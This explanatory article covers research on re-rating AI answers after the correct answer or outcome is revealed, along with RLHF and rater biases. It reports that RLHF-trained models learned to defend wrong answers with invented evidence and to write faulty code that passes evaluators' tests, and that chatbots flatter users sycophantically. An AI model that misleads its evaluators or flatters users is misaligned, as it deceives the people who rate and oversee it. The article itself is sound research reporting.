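# Re-rating AI answers after the correct answer or outcome is revealed

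## What does it mean to rate an AI answer again after the outcome is known?

In a re-rating study, a person rates an AI assistant's answer, learns whether it was right or what resulted from following it, and then rates it again. Researchers compare the two ratings to find out how much the initial approval depended on the answer's quality and how much on its fluency, confident tone or flattery. The method grew out of older psychology research on how people judge decisions once they know the outcome.

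Rating an AI answer again after the outcome is known means judging the same answer with new knowledge of how it turned out. For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but an online store doesn't list the features of the three sets it sells. The shopper asks the store's chatbot which sets have 8K, and it says that two of them do. The shopper buys one of those two and rates the chatbot's help 5 out of 5. The shopper then learns that the set does not have 8K, and a researcher asks for a new rating of the same help. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) print a false reply of this sort from a chatbot that ran on Meta's Llama 2 model, and they took human participants through the same steps.

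### Why the early approval matters

People nearly always rate AI answers when they read them. Chat applications put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply, ask for a satisfaction score from 1 to 5, or show two replies and ask which is better. On Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for one, and then learns which models wrote them, according to the site's *How It Works*. Learning the models' names doesn't tell the visitor which answer was correct. Arena uses the votes in public leaderboards and passes some of the feedback on to developers.

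A rating can be used to judge an assistant or to train one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, notes that the use varies by application. Meta has done both with one signal, the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot and to forecast how users would receive new versions.

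Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model towards outputs that people rate highly or prefer. As Lambert sets it out, developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect people's preferences between answers and fit a separate *reward model* to them, which predicts how much people would like any given answer. Then they have the language model write new answers, score those with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the standard formula, if the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

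P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Developers tune the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. The scores reflect truth only if those people could recognise it, and Lambert warns that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown.

RLHF is now one of several parts of training. In mathematics, for example, a program can often check the result, so developers can reward correctness directly. Most shopping or travel advice can't be checked this way, so developers still have to use human approval as a substitute for correctness.

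People who rate an answer as soon as they read it are partly predicting how useful it will be. The usefulness of the television advice depends on what the shopper ends up with, which the shopper has to guess mainly from what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues argue that a system trained on such ratings is rewarded for raising expectations, whether or not its advice is good. This concern overlaps with *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

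In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and users who tried it before the full release had seemed to like it. Ratings given on the spot were therefore part of both the training and the check on the training. That August, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

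### The two ratings and the shift

The *first rating* is the one that a person gives before learning whether the answer was correct or how it turned out. The *second rating* is the same person's rating of the same answer or assistant after learning that. The *rating shift* is the second minus the first:

Δ = R₂ − R₁

A shopper whose rating goes from 5 to 2 has a shift of −3, and a negative shift means that approval fell. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the change by the same subtraction in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. They also ask people how harmful a reply was, and on that scale a positive shift means that people judged the reply more harmful than before.

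The change in rating can be hard to interpret. Someone who starts at 5 on a five-point scale can only keep that rating or lower it. Scales also differ. Liang and colleagues collect satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5 but plot them from −1 to 1, so a one-point change appears as half a unit. If half the participants learn that the assistant was right and raise their ratings by a point, while the other half learn that it was wrong and lower theirs by a point, the mean shift is zero even though everyone's rating changed. A mean shift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the participants learned between the two ratings.

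### What the person learns

In a *correctness reveal*, researchers tell the rater the right answer, and therefore whether the AI was right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed people a screenshot of a chatbot conversation, asked for ratings, and on the next screen gave the correct response and stated whether the chatbot had been correct. One conversation was about caring for a snake plant, which needs little water and indirect light. The wrong version of the answer advised watering it every day and putting it in direct sunlight. Participants who saw that version were told it was incorrect, without anyone having to try the advice on a plant.

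A *consequence reveal* shows the rater what followed, or would follow, from acting on the answer. The consequence may be real, as when the owner of the snake plant finds it rotting on the windowsill. Gebreegziabher and colleagues try to catch such moments with a browser extension called BITE. It prompts the user for a rating after a chat about, say, travel, and again when an email arrives that seems to belong to the same plan, such as a booking confirmation. They treat the email as a cue to ask again, not as proof that the user acted on the advice or that the advice caused anything.

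Researchers can also describe or simulate a consequence. Participants in an online shopping experiment can read what their purchase turned out to be without owning it. In Liang and colleagues' training method, a language model simulates what a customer would probably do after the conversation and what would result, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving feedback. Both approaches are quick and expose nobody to harm. But raters don't actually lose anything when a loss is only described, so they may well react to it more mildly than to a real one.

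The outcome of following an answer doesn't always show whether the answer was correct. Warren and colleagues also used a conversation about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, in which the wrong answer gives a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. One patient might take the larger dose and be fine, while another might take the right dose and react badly to it. A rater who heard only how the two patients fared could prefer the dangerous answer. The television case involves both kinds of reveal, because the missing 8K is a result of the purchase and also proof that the chatbot was wrong.

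Reveals also differ in how much they disclose. Liang and colleagues distinguish *partial hindsight*, where the evaluator gets limited information about the outcome, from *oracle hindsight*, where the evaluator gets all of it. In their human experiment, buyers learned whether the item met their requirement before rating again, while people who had bought nothing gave their later rating without any further information.

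### What the person rates

A shopper who marks the chatbot down to 2 might be judging the reply about 8K, the chatbot as a whole, how far to believe it next time, or whether to come back. Warren and colleagues asked participants separate questions about how accurate the response was, how much they would trust the chatbot's responses, their overall impression of it, how likely they were to use it, and how likely they were to recommend it.

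In that design, participants rate only trust and overall impression both before and after the reveal, so only those two ratings have a measurable shift. They rate accuracy only beforehand, which is sensible because once the researchers have announced that an answer is wrong, an accuracy rating would mostly repeat the announcement. The questions about using and recommending the chatbot come only after the reveal, so the answers can be used to compare people who saw a right answer with people who saw a wrong one, but not to measure how much any one person's opinion changed.

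Learning the correct answer affects these ratings to different degrees. It more or less settles whether the reply about 8K was accurate. But that reply is a single sample of the chatbot's work, so how much it should change a person's trust depends on what they had seen before. Their wish to use the chatbot again also depends on other things, such as whether a better option is available, so they can reasonably think less of it and keep using it.

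Overall satisfaction is the hardest of these measures to interpret because it combines several qualities. Liang and colleagues had a language model stand in for customers and told it to reserve the top score for service that was clear, accurate, relevant and pleasant. A false reply in a smooth conversation meets only some of these criteria, so two honest raters could score it differently. Gebreegziabher and colleagues instead collect separate scores for qualities such as usefulness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and trust, which makes it easier to see which ratings changed. Even a clarity rating can change once someone has tried to follow the instructions.

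### Two readings of a fall

If the rating falls, the shopper may be correcting an uninformed score, having first approved of a reply that sounded helpful when they could not see the television's specification. But they may instead be marking down good help because bad luck led to a bad outcome.

In the television case, the first reading is clearly right. Liang and colleagues give their chatbot the full table of features and hide it from the customer, so a false claim about 8K was a bad answer from the start. Suppose instead that the chatbot reads the table correctly and recommends a set with 8K and a good reliability record, but the unit burns out within a week and the shopper again lowers the rating from 5 to 2. The shift is −3 in both cases, so the number alone doesn't distinguish the false claim from the faulty unit. A second rating is not automatically the true one, and Gebreegziabher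 and colleagues state that their system does not decide which rating is "correct".

*Justified updating* means changing a rating because the reveal carries real information about the quality of the answer or the reliability of its source. *Outcome bias* means judging the quality of a decision or piece of advice by a result that carries no further information about that quality. The classic test comes from Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They described a heart operation that kills 8% of the people who have it, and asked for a judgement of a physician's decision to go ahead, once where the patient lived and once where the patient died. The readers already had the odds that the physician had, so the death gave them no reason to think worse of the decision. (Where a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result can be a fair clue.)

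*Hindsight bias* is the habit of overestimating how predictable a result was once it is known. An early statement of it is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). It differs from outcome bias, which concerns how good the decision was rather than how likely the result seemed. Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities in their stories to keep the two separate, but in ordinary life each can strengthen the other. For example, a shopper who comes to feel that the burnt-out set was always going to fail will also find the recommendation careless.

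Experiments on hindsight bias can look like re-rating studies, but the task is different. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* describes a common version in which people estimate how many muscles humans use for talking, later see the correct figure of 72, and then try to recall their own estimate. If someone estimated 30, recalling a number closer to 72 is a mistake, because the task is to remember the original estimate. In a re-rating study, people make a fresh judgement, so moving towards the facts may be the right thing to do.

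### Thinking again without a new fact

A researcher could also ask people to reconsider their ratings without revealing the correct answer. The shopper might then notice that the chatbot gave no source for its claim, or become suspicious of its cheerful tone, but would still not know whether the television had 8K. A lower second rating would suggest that the first was hasty, but it could also reflect a change of mood or a guess that the researcher wanted a different rating.

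Everyday studies tend to mix reflection with news. When BITE asks for its later rating, time has passed, the original question and reply are back on the screen, and the user may or may not have found out something that bears on them. In an experiment, researchers can pull these apart with a *no-reveal control*, a group that rates twice without learning anything in between, which shows how ratings move by themselves. The effect of the reveal is then a difference between two average shifts:

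effect of the reveal = mean Δ (reveal group) − mean Δ (no-reveal group)

If people who learn that the answer was wrong lower their ratings by 1.5 points on average, and people who learn nothing lower theirs by 0.3, the reveal accounts for 1.2 points of the drop. That difference still includes both justified updating and any outcome bias, because comparing with the control group removes only the change that would have happened without the reveal.

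## Why do people approve of fluent or flattering answers that are wrong?

A shopper who asks a chatbot about 8K televisions and can't see the specifications has to base the first rating on visible features, such as how well the reply reads, how long and detailed it is, how sure it sounds, whether it gives reasons or sources, how friendly it is, and whether it agrees with what the shopper already thought. These are sensible signs to use when judging people, since someone who explains a subject clearly and in detail usually knows something about it. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so the same signs are much less reliable when an AI gives the answer.

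People may approve of a wrong answer because they couldn't have known it was wrong, because they could have checked but didn't, or because they wanted it to be true and preferred not to find out. Revealing the correct answer or outcome doesn't help equally in all three cases.

### When the rater cannot know

Fluency is the most general of these cues because almost every AI answer is fluent. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators scored replies from several anonymous language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-formed wrong answers pass. They also conflated criteria such as correctness and relevance. Both the tasks and the scoring forms changed between rounds, so the study can't show how much fluency alone affected the scores.

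*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites older studies, from 2023, in which people approved of flawed replies that were wordy or assertive.

Chatbots also give reasons for their answers, and the reasons can persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problems. The AI had answered four of the eight incorrectly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. One group saw only the AI's answer, and four other groups also saw some kind of explanation.

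| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw an answer without any argument for it accepted more than half of the wrong answers, with little basis for judging them except that an AI had given them. Adding an argument in favour raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about 4 percentage points. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is only a few judgments, and the main text gives no significance tests.

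Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people regardless of correctness. Their figures support a weaker claim, because an argument in favour of the answer raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 points. They define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer, compared with 43.9% when they also saw an argument in favour and 40.9% when they saw arguments on both sides.

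Their results on helpfulness matter more for anyone who collects ratings. When participants said the model's full reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their verdicts were correct. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their verdicts were correct. So a high helpfulness rating may show little more than that the reader was convinced.

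Citations might do better, since they point to something outside the answer. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 90 people ten statements about visits to an online shop, four of them false. One false statement was that the shop had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844 times. Participants rated how accurate each statement seemed, from −3 to +3. A third of them saw only the statements, a third also saw the computer code behind them, and the rest saw citations that listed the steps of the analysis and marked any error in red.

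People rated the false statements +1.63 on average with no support, +0.03 with code and −2.17 with citations. With no support, they rated the true statements lower than the false ones, at +1.11 on average.

These citations had already been checked for the reader, so the low score doesn't show how people treat ordinary ones. Evidence on ordinary citations is mixed. Law and colleagues mention an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which clickable web sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but Oliveira and colleagues found that superficially plausible citations helped hide errors from their evaluators. A citation presumably helps only if someone opens it or the system compares it with the claim.

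Even evidence that people can't easily read may raise their ratings. In a companion experiment by Law and colleagues, all ten statements were true, and showing the code raised the average rating from +0.93 to +2.44. Of the 30 people who saw the code, 17 were beginners at programming or had never programmed. They may have relied on the printed results beside the code, which are easier to compare with a statement, or found the presence of code reassuring.

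### How training on approval can hide errors

If people reward persuasive wrong answers, a model trained on their approval may learn to write more of them. Wen and colleagues tested this with a small version of Llama 2. For each question about a passage several thousand words long, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers compared its output before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

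Training the model with a reward model built on votes from Arena raised the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for this task, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model's accuracy barely improved. Both comparisons use only questions that the model got wrong before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise.

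Wen and colleagues also had ten computing and engineering students judge programs written by a second model. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests, yet the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points after the model was trained.

Nobody had told either model to mislead people. The evaluators' comments suggest that the question-answering model had learned to defend wrong choices with selective or invented evidence. In a pilot for the programming task, students usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the model wrote faulty programs that passed the students' own tests, and its code became harder to read.

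The evaluators had the passage, and with unlimited time many would have found the right answer. But they had only three minutes, which made finding it impractical, so they were almost as limited as someone who cannot know the answer. Raters who work quickly through long answers face much the same problem.

Palod and colleagues later tested newer DeepSeek models and found that adding a persuasive argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. Wen and colleagues had found a rise of about 24 points, but they compared a model before and after RLHF, while Palod and colleagues compared answers with and without an argument, so the smaller result doesn't refute the larger one.

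### When the rater could have checked

Raters often have all the information they need to find the mistake. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment. A brief on the screen listed the requirements, and the assistant replied in about 200 words. One of the three replies met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. In one case, the brief required a smart lock to be installed within a week, but the reply recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch this mistake by comparing the reply with the brief.

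Participants rated the faulty replies only 0.35 points less useful than the sound ones on a seven-point scale. A small gap is partly reasonable, because two of the three main paragraphs in a faulty reply were fine. But participants also chose to use the faulty replies unchanged 39% of the time when the assistant answered straight away, and 52% of the time when it had first asked them two questions about their preferences.

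The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, and people spent less time reading the replies, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81. The version of the assistant whose mistakes people accepted more often would therefore have scored higher on satisfaction.

At the end of the study, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants said they had noticed 45% of the mistakes, and had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of those cases. They had kept it 92% of the time when they had noticed nothing, and 90% of the time when they had suspected a problem but not identified it.

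Hindsight bias may have led some people to say they had noticed a mistake when they hadn't. Participants had described the mistake in writing in only 72% of the cases where they later said they had noticed it.

More people probably miss errors that take more work to find. In a pilot with 21 participants, six identified a broken requirement. Only one identified a factual error, and finding it required comparing the reply with its sources.

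People don't always use a web search when they're offered one. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions and gave them a chatbot that was wrong half of the time. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit these websites. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to how likely people were to check its answer.

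Visiting these websites didn't predict more accurate answers either, possibly because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources were confusing or in conflict. For example, they asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot said Asian elephants.

Yazan and colleagues also tested warmth. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, and others used one that gave the same information but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with a cheerful offer to continue. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant would choose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = .030). The estimate for right answers was nearly as large but just short of statistical significance (p = .057).

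Warmth may therefore make people agree with a chatbot more, whether it is right or wrong. The researchers recorded which answer people chose but didn't ask them to rate the chatbot's answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about first ratings.

### When the rater wants the answer to be true

Participants in the experiments above had little reason to hope for one answer over another, but people who ask whether they were right to stop speaking to a friend usually hope for a particular answer. A sycophantic reply gives them that answer, and they may not want to look for evidence against it.

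In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, when giving advice, 11 leading AI models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such advice.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute adapted from an online forum. Forum users had voted that the person asking was in the wrong, but the participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

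People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. They also felt 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on these judgements were smallest in the live conversations, where sycophancy still shifted people's view of their own conduct by about one point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with three quarters after a critical one.

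In the imagined disputes, participants gave higher ratings to advice that moved them further from the forum's verdict. That verdict is only a majority opinion, though a fairly clear one. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have deserved the support.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote warm and machine-like versions of the replies. How far people felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply took their side, and tone made no significant difference. Yazan and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because people who are unsure of a fact are more influenced by a friendly tone than people who are judging their own behaviour.

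The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery.

Cheng and colleagues also didn't test directly whether people wanted to avoid the truth. For example, they could have offered participants the forum's verdict and counted how many turned it down. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many didn't realise they were being flattered.

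This preference can also affect how models develop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded in a 2024 paper that human preference judgements probably contribute to sycophancy, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### What a reveal can repair

A correctness reveal works best for people who could not have known the answer was wrong, because it gives them the fact they were missing. Ratings of the false shop statements in the experiment by Law and colleagues suggest how large the change could be. People who saw a false statement alone rated it +1.63 on average, while those who saw the error marked in red rated it −2.17, a difference of 3.8 points on a scale that spans six. Different people gave the two ratings, so the difference doesn't measure how much anyone changed their rating after seeing the error.

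Revealing the correct answer to a question helps people judge only that one answer. Someone who learns that a snake plant doesn't need daily watering can re-rate the chatbot's advice about it, but will find the next answer, about an orchid, just as hard to judge.

Revealing the correct answer or outcome can also help people who could have checked and didn't, because they no longer have to check for themselves. People who could see the code still rated the false shop statements 2.2 points higher on average than people who saw the errors marked. Their second ratings might be harder to interpret, though, because people who feel foolish for missing an obvious mistake may rate the chatbot more harshly.

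Some people notice a mistake and accept the answer anyway, perhaps because it is good enough for their purpose. Revealing the mistake tells them nothing new, so they have no reason to change their ratings. Zheng and colleagues could have measured this when they explained the mistakes to their participants, but they didn't ask them to rate the answers' usefulness again.

A reveal can help people who would rather not know the truth if the flattery concerned something that others can verify. An entrepreneur whose chatbot praised an optimistic sales forecast will eventually see the sales figures. Personal disputes seldom have a correct answer to reveal. The closest substitute may be other people's opinions, which the user can dismiss. If a chatbot sides with the user in an argument with a friend and the friend never calls again, the user can blame the friend. In such cases, the second rating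 may stay high because the advice was good or because the user has rejected the evidence against it. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking participants whether they believe the revealed information.

Even a lower second rating wouldn't prove that the person had changed their mind about the dispute. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although an AI had written all the replies. People gave lower ratings to replies they believed came from an AI, but sycophancy affected their judgement of the dispute equally whichever label they saw. A reveal could likewise make users think less of the chatbot while they remain sure they were right. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to re-judge the dispute as well as the answer.

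## What happens to ratings when people are told whether the answer was correct?

People lower their ratings a great deal when they learn that a chatbot's answer was wrong, and raise them a little when they learn that it was right. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Warren and colleagues. Before participants learned which answers were correct, they rated right and wrong answers almost the same. Afterwards, correctness affected their ratings more than anything else the researchers had varied.

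The experiment ran in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults from the polling firm YouGov's online panel, all of whom used generative AI at least once a month. Each person saw one phone screenshot of a question and a chatbot's reply, and had to study it for at least 30 seconds. The question's topic (gardening, mathematics or medicine) and whether the reply was right or wrong were randomly assigned.

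The mathematics question asked for the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons on a frictionless surface. The right reply stated Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and divided 4 by 2 to get 2 metres per second squared. The wrong reply stated the law as acceleration equals mass times force, and multiplied to get 8. Both replies named Newton, listed the given values and set out the working line by line. A reader could have spotted the mistake by remembering the law, or by noticing that under the wrong formula the same force would accelerate a heavier block more.

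Some participants saw only the reply. The others also saw one of five indicators of how reliable it was:

- a label giving high or low confidence
- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a more prominent speech bubble giving high or low confidence
- icons showing sources
- source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, such as a remark that plant experts agree

The researchers varied the stated confidence separately from correctness, so a wrong reply could come with high confidence and a right one with low.

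### Ratings before the reveal

On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated the right replies 3.776 on average and the wrong ones 3.628. Researchers often compare such differences across questions using *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Here *d* was 0.16. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of a right reply would be higher than a random rating of a wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

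With thousands of participants, even a gap that small is statistically clear, so the first ratings contained some information about correctness. But a single person's rating was almost useless for telling whether the reply was right.

The physics mistake doesn't seem to have been easier to notice than the others, even though people could have caught it with a school formula, while few would know the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong replies didn't vary significantly by topic.

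Stated confidence affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual correctness did. People rated replies 3.77 for accuracy when they saw a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. The same group rated correct replies 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The researchers had set the confidence level without regard to whether the reply was correct, so it carried no information about correctness.

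The form of the indicator mattered less. Plain confidence labels produced the highest trust and percentages the lowest, but the difference was small (d = 0.13). Source icons on their own made a slightly better first impression than percentages or speech bubbles.

### Ratings after the reveal

After learning whether the reply was correct, participants again rated their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in ratings (d) between people who saw a correct reply and people who saw a wrong one.

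| What people rated | Gap before the reveal | Gap after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reply | 0.16 | not asked |
| Trust in the chatbot | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Overall impression | 0.12 | 2.40 |

On the same bell-curve assumption, a gap of 1.94 means there is about a 91% chance that a random person who saw a right reply would report more trust than a random person who saw a wrong one.

After the reveal, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust (p = .115) or overall impression (p = .132). This would be expected if people had been using the indicators as clues to correctness, since they didn't need clues once they knew the answer. The topic still mattered a little. People trusted the medical chatbot less than the others both before and after the reveal, so the second ratings didn't depend only on whether the answer was correct.

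Warren and colleagues also calculated how much each person's ratings changed, for the roughly 4,100 participants who had seen a confidence indicator. Trust rose by 0.454 points on average when the reply turned out to be right and fell by 1.419 when it turned out to be wrong. Overall impressions rose by 0.427 and fell by 1.848. Trust fell about three times as much as it rose, and overall impressions fell more than four times as much as they rose.

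Part of this imbalance arises because most people already leaned towards thinking the reply was accurate, so hearing that it was incorrect gave them more reason to change their rating than hearing that it was correct. A high first rating also leaves more room on the scale to fall than to rise. Whether the larger fall also involves bias depends on how much a single error should count against a chatbot.

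The imbalance makes average shifts misleading. Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer a fraction p of the time, and users react to each reveal as these participants did. The average change in trust would be

mean Δ = 0.454p − 1.419(1 − p)

The average change in trust is zero when about 76% of answers are correct. A company that told users whether each answer was right could therefore find no average change in trust for a chatbot that was wrong about a quarter of the time, even though the wrong answers had greatly reduced trust. For overall impressions, the average change is zero at about 81% correct. In the experiment, where about half of the replies were wrong, average trust fell by roughly half a point.

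The change in trust also varied more from person to person when people learned that the reply was wrong (standard deviation 1.23 points) than when they learned it was right (0.77 points). Some people must have lost far more than 1.4 points of trust after a wrong reply, and others little or none.

### Did dangerous mistakes cost more?

The experiment gives no sign that the wrong medical reply reduced trust in the chatbot more than the wrong gardening reply did, even though its error was more serious. The medical reply recommended a starting dose five times too high, while the gardening reply would at worst kill a houseplant. The change in trust didn't differ reliably between topics, and the effect of a right or wrong reply didn't depend on the topic either.

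One possible reason is that people trusted the medical chatbot less to begin with, so their trust had less room to fall. Another is that participants learned that the dose was incorrect but not what the larger dose could do to a patient, so they would have had to work out the danger themselves.

After the reveal, participants also rated how likely they were to use the chatbot, from 1 (not at all likely) to 5 (extremely likely). The average was 3.58 for people who had seen a right reply and 1.76, less than "somewhat likely", for people who had seen a wrong one.

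People might be more forgiving in practice. In a separate survey of 1,000 regular AI users by the same researchers, about 81% said a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the past 30 days, and all 1,000 still used one at least monthly. The survey excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots because of mistakes, so its results don't show how common that is. But these users could weigh an error against many useful answers, whereas people in the experiment had seen the chatbot answer only once.

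### Why a confident mistake may cost more

Trust fell by an average of 0.566 points among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator and by 0.412 points among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Both figures combine right and wrong replies. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may judge a confident error harshly because the indicator led them to expect a correct answer.

Their interviews with eight AI users fit this explanation. Asked to imagine a wrong answer with high stated confidence, one said, "I would probably not use AI again." Another was more forgiving of a wrong answer with low stated confidence, because the indicator had at least given some warning.

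A larger fall in trust after a confident mistake doesn't necessarily mean that people penalized the confidence. Suppose a high-confidence label raises the first trust rating from 3.4 to 3.6, and everyone who then learns that the reply was wrong gives a rating of 2.0. Trust falls by 1.6 points with the label and 1.4 without it, but both groups end up trusting the chatbot equally, and the falls differ only because the label raised the first rating.

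However, the effect of stated confidence on the change in trust depended slightly on whether the reply was right (p = .025). If high confidence raised initial trust equally for every reply, and the reveal then cancelled that increase, the effect should have been the same for right and wrong replies. But learning that a reply was wrong could remove the extra trust that the label had created, while learning that it was right could leave that trust in place. The label would then affect the size of the fall more than the size of the rise, even if nobody was penalizing replies for being confident and wrong.

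To establish a penalty for confident mistakes, researchers would have to show that people end up trusting a chatbot less after one than after the same mistake made with low confidence. Comparing the changes in trust isn't enough.

High confidence lowered the average change in trust by only about 0.15 points, while the changes for right and wrong replies were almost 1.9 points apart. The interviewee who expected to give up AI probably either overestimated how much the label matters or pictured a more serious mistake than any in the experiment.

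Interviewees also disagreed about what stated confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. A mistake at 85% confidence should surprise that person most, because someone who reads the figure as a probability would expect about 15 wrong answers in every 100.

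### Limits of the experiment

Participants looked at a screenshot of someone else's conversation. They had no decision to make and lost nothing if the reply was wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that this may have given people less reason to examine the replies and indicators, which could help explain why the first ratings were so similar.

The wording of the second set of questions is a more serious problem. The questions began, "Knowing that the response was incorrect [or correct], please rate your final impression". Participants had already learned the verdict on the previous screen, so some may have taken the unnecessary reminder as a hint that their ratings should change. Part of the large gap after the reveal could therefore come from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

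A second accuracy rating would mostly have repeated the verdict, but it would also have helped identify people who didn't believe it. For example, a gardener who has watered a snake plant every day for years without harm might not believe that the advice was wrong. If that person's trust stayed the same, it would be because they rejected the verdict, not because they forgave the mistake.

Finally, the experiment had no control condition in which people rated replies a second time without learning whether they were correct. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between right and wrong replies, since any general drift in ratings should affect both groups equally. But drift could distort the size of each group's shift. If trust tends to fall by 0.2 points when people rate a second time, for example, then learning that the reply was right added about 0.65 points, and learning that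 it was wrong took away only about 1.22.

### Earlier experiments with search engines

This drift may be large enough to matter. Wu, Kelly and Huang (2012), in *User Evaluation of Query Quality*, used a similar design with search engines. Forty people read about someone's information problem, such as finding out when Harley-Davidson was founded, and rated the query that person had typed. They then looked through a page of ten search results and rated the query again. Each participant did this for eight problems.

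At the end, participants repeated the procedure for two of the problems, without access to their earlier ratings. The ratings they gave before seeing the results hardly changed, but the ratings they gave afterward rose by 0.40 points on a five-point scale for simple factual searches and by 0.43 for more open-ended ones. They had seen the same results before, although they may have read them differently the second time.

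Those increases are nearly as large as the 0.454-point rise in trust that Warren and colleagues found after telling people that a reply was right. The two experiments differ too much to use one to correct the other's results. Small rises in ratings are hard to interpret without a control group, but a fall of 1.4 points is much harder to attribute to drift.

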